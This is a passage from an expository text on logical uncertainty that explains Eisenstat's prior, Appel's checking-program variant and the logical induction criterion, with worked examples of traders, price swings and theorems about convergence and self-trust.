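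Eisenstat's reasoner meets the last three conditions, so it must violate the first. Its model of the presenter gives a fixed positive chance at every step that the next sentence will be Con(PA) or its negation, so it assigns probability 0 to the presenter listing only theorems of PA. A more sophisticated model could not avoid this completely, because Demski's proof requires only some positive probability that the presenter will eventually claim every theorem of PA. Any computable reasoner who trusts the presenter and meets the third condition must therefore assign probability 0 to the presenter doing this, even though an honest and tireless mathematician would.

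Trusting the speaker a little less doesn't help much. Suppose the listener gives any statement X a probability of at least 0.9, conditional on the speaker eventually claiming X. If the listener also becomes more than 90% sure that the speaker is listing PA's theorems, it still gives each theorem a probability above 0.8.

Demski's post offered no practical case in which Bayes' rule fails for this reason. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to the post, proposes one. Two camps of news sources each want to persuade us, and we don't know how reliable any source is. If either camp persuades us, we will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. This is a real difficulty, but it differs from Demski's. His listener never doubts what the speaker claims, and the trouble comes entirely from the listener's inability to work out all the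 consequences of its own hypothesis.

### Learning rules about the announcements

In February 2018, two years before Demski's argument, Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tried to give Eisenstat's reasoner a limited ability to learn. If every sentence a machine has printed so far has turned out to be true, the reasoner should come to trust the machine's later output, even when it cannot check that output.

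*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an earlier variant of Demski's 2012 prior that had this ability. The variant draws programs at random instead of sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, so a single draw can add infinitely many axioms, such as all the induction axioms of PA. But Appel observes that Eisenstat's prior is computable because its process is almost certain to meet φ or ¬φ by a known time. That reasoning doesn't apply to the variant, because a program might print φ after any deadline we set.

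Appel therefore draws programs that check sequences instead of printing them. Each one reads a finite sequence of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. For example, a program might reject any sequence that contains both "machine M prints φ" and ¬φ. A test for propositional consistency is another such program, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case in which it is the only one. The process works like this:

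1. It adds randomly drawn checking programs to a pool, leaving out any that reject the sequence so far.
2. It draws a sentence φ and runs every program in the pool on the sequence extended by φ and on the sequence extended by ¬φ. It removes programs that exceed the time limit or reject both.
3. If some of the rest accept only φ and others only ¬φ, it chooses between the two at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side. It then removes the programs on the losing side.

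Programs that describe the presenter correctly stay in the pool, and the others drop out as the announcements come in. Appel expected, but did not prove, that the reasoner would thereby learn every rule that the announcements follow and that a program can check in time.

Appel also wanted to drop the demand for full propositional consistency. A formula that combines 300 statements has a truth table with 2³⁰⁰ rows, too many for any physical computer to check. Eisenstat's reasoner is certain of every tautology of that size, whereas mathematicians can be quite unsure about such formulas. Appel hoped a weaker check would be enough, one that rejects a sequence only if it contains φ, some other sentences, and an explicit statement that those other sentences together imply ¬φ.

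An update to the post reports a problem with this. The process can reach a sequence where the weaker check rules out adding either φ or ¬φ, and step 2 then removes the check from the pool. Looking ahead, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a rule that has held for every announcement so far will eventually fail. Appel was also unable to combine the prior with ordinary prediction. A reasoner might have good reason to believe that neither φ nor ¬φ will appear for an astronomically long time, but the prior is computable only because one of them is almost certain to appear by a known time.

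## Logical induction: beliefs set as prices in a market

Eisenstat's reasoner eventually settles on a probability for every sentence, but unlike the reasoner in *Logical Induction*, it never learns from patterns in what it hears. The *Logical Induction* reasoner doesn't update by Bayes' rule, and its probabilities may be incoherent on any given day. They have to meet a single condition, which is stated by comparing the reasoner to a stock market. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents this approach as one answer to how to give probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

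### Shares in sentences

Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, at which it will both buy and sell the share. We treat this price as its probability for φ.

The presenter is a program that announces sentences over time and never retracts one. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has announced by day n. For example, it might announce each theorem of PA on day n, where n is the number of characters in the theorem's shortest proof. A presenter can also base its announcements on the reasoner's earlier prices. The reasoner is a program too, so the two together still form a program that lists sentences.

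A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

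Traders can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose Con(PA) costs 20 cents and ¬Con(PA) costs 30 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a pair that is certain to be worth $1, although PA proves neither sentence.

### The criterion

To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, we consider every possibility that the announcements leave open. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that obeys propositional logic and makes everything in Dₙ true. The trader's net worth in such a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value its shares would have there. A trader exploits the market if both of these conditions hold:

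1. There is a fixed amount b such that, on every day, its net worth is at least −b in every world plausible on that day.
2. There is no upper limit on its net worth. For any amount, on some day it is worth more than that in some world plausible on that day.

The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices meet this criterion.

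Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the presenter announces the sentence on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition uses plausible worlds. If shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, the prices would measure provability, and a share in an unprovable sentence would be worthless. Plausible worlds let such sentences keep a positive probability.

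*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an informal reason to expect that a reasoner who meets the criterion will have good beliefs. If a program can quickly detect a pattern among true sentences but the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market. For example, suppose no trader can predict certain remote digits of π. Before the reasoner has time to calculate these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digits get more remote.

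### How the algorithm sets the prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* meets the criterion for any computable presenter. It works as follows:

1. It lists all the efficiently computable traders, by pairing every program with every possible time limit of the right kind.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy scales down any trade that could take its net worth below −b in a plausible world.
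3. It combines the copies into one large trader, which we can call the firm. The copy of the kth trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b) in the firm and joins on day k.
4. On day n it looks for prices at which the firm's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Such prices always exist. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Since the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. A program can then search for fractions close enough to these prices.

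The firm gains less than $1 in total over all days. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and lose at most $2 in total on the others, so the firm's gains would have no limit. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader exploits the market.

### Why endless swings are impossible

Suppose that the price of some sentence φ keeps falling to 30 cents and rising again to 70. A trader can profit from this while never holding more than one share. When the price is below 40 cents, it buys part of the share: half of what it still lacks at 35 cents, and all of it at 30 or less. When the price is above 60 cents, it sells half of what it holds at 65 cents, and everything at 70 or more. These gradual steps keep its orders continuous. One swing might go like this:

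| Day | Price of φ | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 cents | buys half a share | ½ | −17.5 cents |
| 3 | 30 cents | buys half a share | 1 | −32.5 cents |
| 4 | 55 cents | none | 1 | −32.5 cents |
| 5 | 65 cents | sells half a share | ½ | 0 |
| 6 | 70 cents | sells half a share | 0 | 35 cents |

In the worst case φ is false and the trader is down 32.5 cents on days 3 and 4. If the same swing happens a hundred times, the trader makes $35. In general it buys below 40 cents and sells above 60, so it gains at least 20 cents on every full swing and never risks more than 40 cents. If the swings never stopped, it would exploit the market.

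The same argument works for any other two prices, so the price of every sentence converges. The limit of one share is necessary because a trader who bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit from each batch, but its possible losses would be unbounded.

This argument holds whichever sentences the presenter announces. A presenter who could make a Bayesian reasoner's probability swing forever can't do the same to a logical inductor, even if the presenter leaves out half the evidence.

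We can also calculate a limit on the number of swings for this algorithm. The firm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on the other copies, so the kth trader's copy with a $1 budget gains less than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. If our trader is the hundredth on the list, the price can make at most about 4 × 10³¹ full swings after day 100. This limit is too large to offer practical protection, and we can't use it to work out when the last swing will happen.

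### What the prices settle on

P∞(φ) is the limit of the price of φ. These limits are coherent. For instance, if the price of an announced theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy one share every day and gain 10 cents on each. If the presenter eventually announces every theorem of PA, P∞ gives each of them probability 1 and is a probability distribution over the completions of PA.

The prices on a particular day can be far from coherent. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a reasoner who, on day 17, prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents but ψ alone at 1 cent, which would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ. This freedom lets the reasoner escape the trolling theorems, which apply to probabilities that are both computable and propositionally coherent. Every Pₙ is computable but may be incoherent, and the limit P∞ is not computable.

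If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, then P∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0 because a trader with $1 could exploit a market in which the price of φ approached 0. The trader buys one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price approached 0, the trader would accumulate shares without limit. Since PA doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true and every one of those shares is worth $1. A similar trader that sells shares prevents the price from approaching 1.

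Now let φ be ¬Con(PA). This sentence is false, so the trader's shares are worthless. But no theorem of PA excludes the worlds where they are valuable, so the criterion still counts their value there. The reasoner therefore never rules out ¬Con(PA) or becomes certain of Con(PA), however many theorems it sees.

*Logical Induction* also gives a minimum for these limits. If PA doesn't refute φ, then

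P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that depends on the reasoner. Unlike the minimum for Eisenstat's prior, this one applies only in the limit. A related theorem covers infinite sets of axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with PA, P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true together.

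In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed the condition that a reasoner become certain of a true universal sentence after seeing it confirmed for every number. *Logical Induction* points out that no reasoner can meet this condition if its probabilities are coherent in the limit and a program can approximate them. The reasoner's doubt about Con(PA) therefore does not come only from using a market.

### Consistency up to a stated length

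The reasoner does become confident that nobody will find a contradiction in PA within any stated length. Let f be any function that a program can compute, and let Cₙ be the sentence

"PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols".

As n grows, the price of Cₙ on day n approaches $1. Each Cₙ is true and can be proved in PA by checking finitely many strings, so C₁, C₂, C₃, … is a list of theorems that a program can print quickly. If the price of Cₙ on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the presenter to announce the theorem, make a profit of at least 5 cents and start again.

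For example, let f(n) be 10ⁿ. Then C₁₀₀ concerns proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and a proof that checked them all would be far longer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. But once the reasoner has learned the pattern, it is nearly certain of each Cₙ by day n. If ZFC is consistent, the reasoner also learns to expect no contradiction from ZFC within such bounds, even if the presenter announces only theorems of PA.

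A reasoner who presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would be just as confident, but a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a program quickly prints a list of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are too long for anyone to have found by then.

None of this conflicts with the second incompleteness theorem. PA proves each Cₙ but not Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length. Artemov's proof has the same gap between the individual cases and the general statement.

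Confidence about finite bounds also doesn't protect the reasoner from a false axiom. Suppose the presenter announces the theorems of M, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). M is consistent, so all the results above apply. M proves its own inconsistency, so the price of the false statement "M is inconsistent" approaches $1. Yet on day n the reasoner also expects that nobody will find a contradiction in M with f(n) or fewer symbols. The misled reasoner who used the consistency rule likewise believed in a contradiction that it never expected to find.

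### Trust in its own future prices

PA can describe any computation, so the reasoner can also price sentences about its own future prices. Suppose a program quickly prints a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and for each n we choose a later day f(n) that is easy to calculate. As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the price that the reasoner, on day n, expects it to have on average on day f(n). When n is large, if the reasoner thinks the later price is equally likely to be 30 or 90 cents, it sets the price on day n at about 60 cents.

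If the reasoner can predict that a presenter will raise the price of such sentences, it raises the price in advance. A coherent, computable Bayesian reasoner can't protect itself by predicting the presenter.

Another theorem concerns what the reasoner would believe if it learned its later price. Let Iₙ be 1 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is clearly above some level p, 0 if it is not above p, and a fraction if it is in a narrow band just above p. Write Eₙ for the average value that the reasoner expects on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that vanishes as n grows,

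Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(Iₙ).

If Eₙ(Iₙ) isn't close to 0, we can divide both sides by it. This means, roughly, that if the reasoner learned that it would later price φₙ above 95 cents, it would now give φₙ a probability of at least 95%.

Sentences like "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents" make the narrow band necessary. If the reasoner learned that the price would be 50 cents or more, it would know that the sentence was false, so it should not defer to its later price. When the sentence is about the price on day n, the price on that day approaches 50 cents as n grows, and no trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

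Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of self-trust, because the trust is only approximate and concerns probabilities. It closely resembles the deference to one's future self that Demski thought a reasoner needed in place of Bayes' rule. But trusting its later prices doesn't make the reasoner certain that PA is consistent, because its later prices for Con(PA) will also be below $1.

### Whether the limit depends on the order

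If the presenter eventually announces all of PA's theorems, the order of announcement doesn't affect the limiting price of any sentence that PA proves or refutes. The criterion doesn't guarantee this for independent sentences. Even for a single order, it doesn't determine their limiting prices, as we can show by changing the prices of a logical inductor.

Let P be the prices of a logical inductor, and let φ be an independent sentence such as ¬Con(PA). Define new prices for every sentence ψ by

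Qₙ(ψ) = [9 × Pₙ(ψ ∧ φ) + Pₙ(ψ ∧ ¬φ)] / [9 × Pₙ(φ) + Pₙ(¬φ)].

In the limit this multiplies the odds of φ by nine. If P∞(φ) was 1/2, the new limit is 9/10. (While the old prices are still incoherent, the formula may give a number above 1, which we then replace with 1.)

Suppose some trader exploits the new prices. We can then build a copy that trades at the old prices. Whenever the original buys a share of ψ at the price Qₙ(ψ), the copy buys nine shares of ψ ∧ φ and one share of ψ ∧ ¬φ. It covers the exact cost by selling 9 × Qₙ(ψ) shares of φ and Qₙ(ψ) shares of ¬φ. When the original sells, the copy makes the opposite trades. In any world where φ is true, the copy gains or loses nine times as much as the original, and in any other world it gains or loses the same amount. So the copy exploits the old prices, which is impossible because they meet the criterion. The new prices therefore meet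 it too.

Suppose an algorithm's limits don't depend on the order in which theorems are announced. We can modify it to use the new prices if the presenter announces "0 = 0" before "1 = 1", and the old prices otherwise. The modified reasoner is a logical inductor in both cases, but its final probability for ¬Con(PA) depends on which of these two trivial theorems the presenter announces first.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* has no such rule built in. But it uses the announcements to determine which worlds are plausible, and hence how much each trader can bet, so the order of the announcements can affect its prices along the way. The theorems in this section follow from the criterion, so we can't use them to determine whether these effects disappear in the limit for independent sentences. We know that they do with Eisenstat's prior.

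### No guarantee by any particular day

The criterion also does not constrain what the reasoner believes on any particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, or make the reasoner nearly certain of Goldbach's conjecture for the first million years. A presenter who only needs to mislead the reasoner until some deadline may therefore succeed.

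As with Eisenstat's prior, no program can calculate how long we must wait for the prices to become accurate. No program can even calculate deadlines by which the prices of PA's theorems must come within given distances of $1. If one could, we could use it to decide whether PA proves any given sentence, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the deadlines. If PA doesn't prove the sentence, its price settles below $1 and so eventually misses a deadline.

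The algorithm is also extremely slow. To set each day's prices, it tries lists of fractions in turn until it finds a suitable one. For each list, it calculates the firm's gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades, and each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. *Logical Induction* calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".
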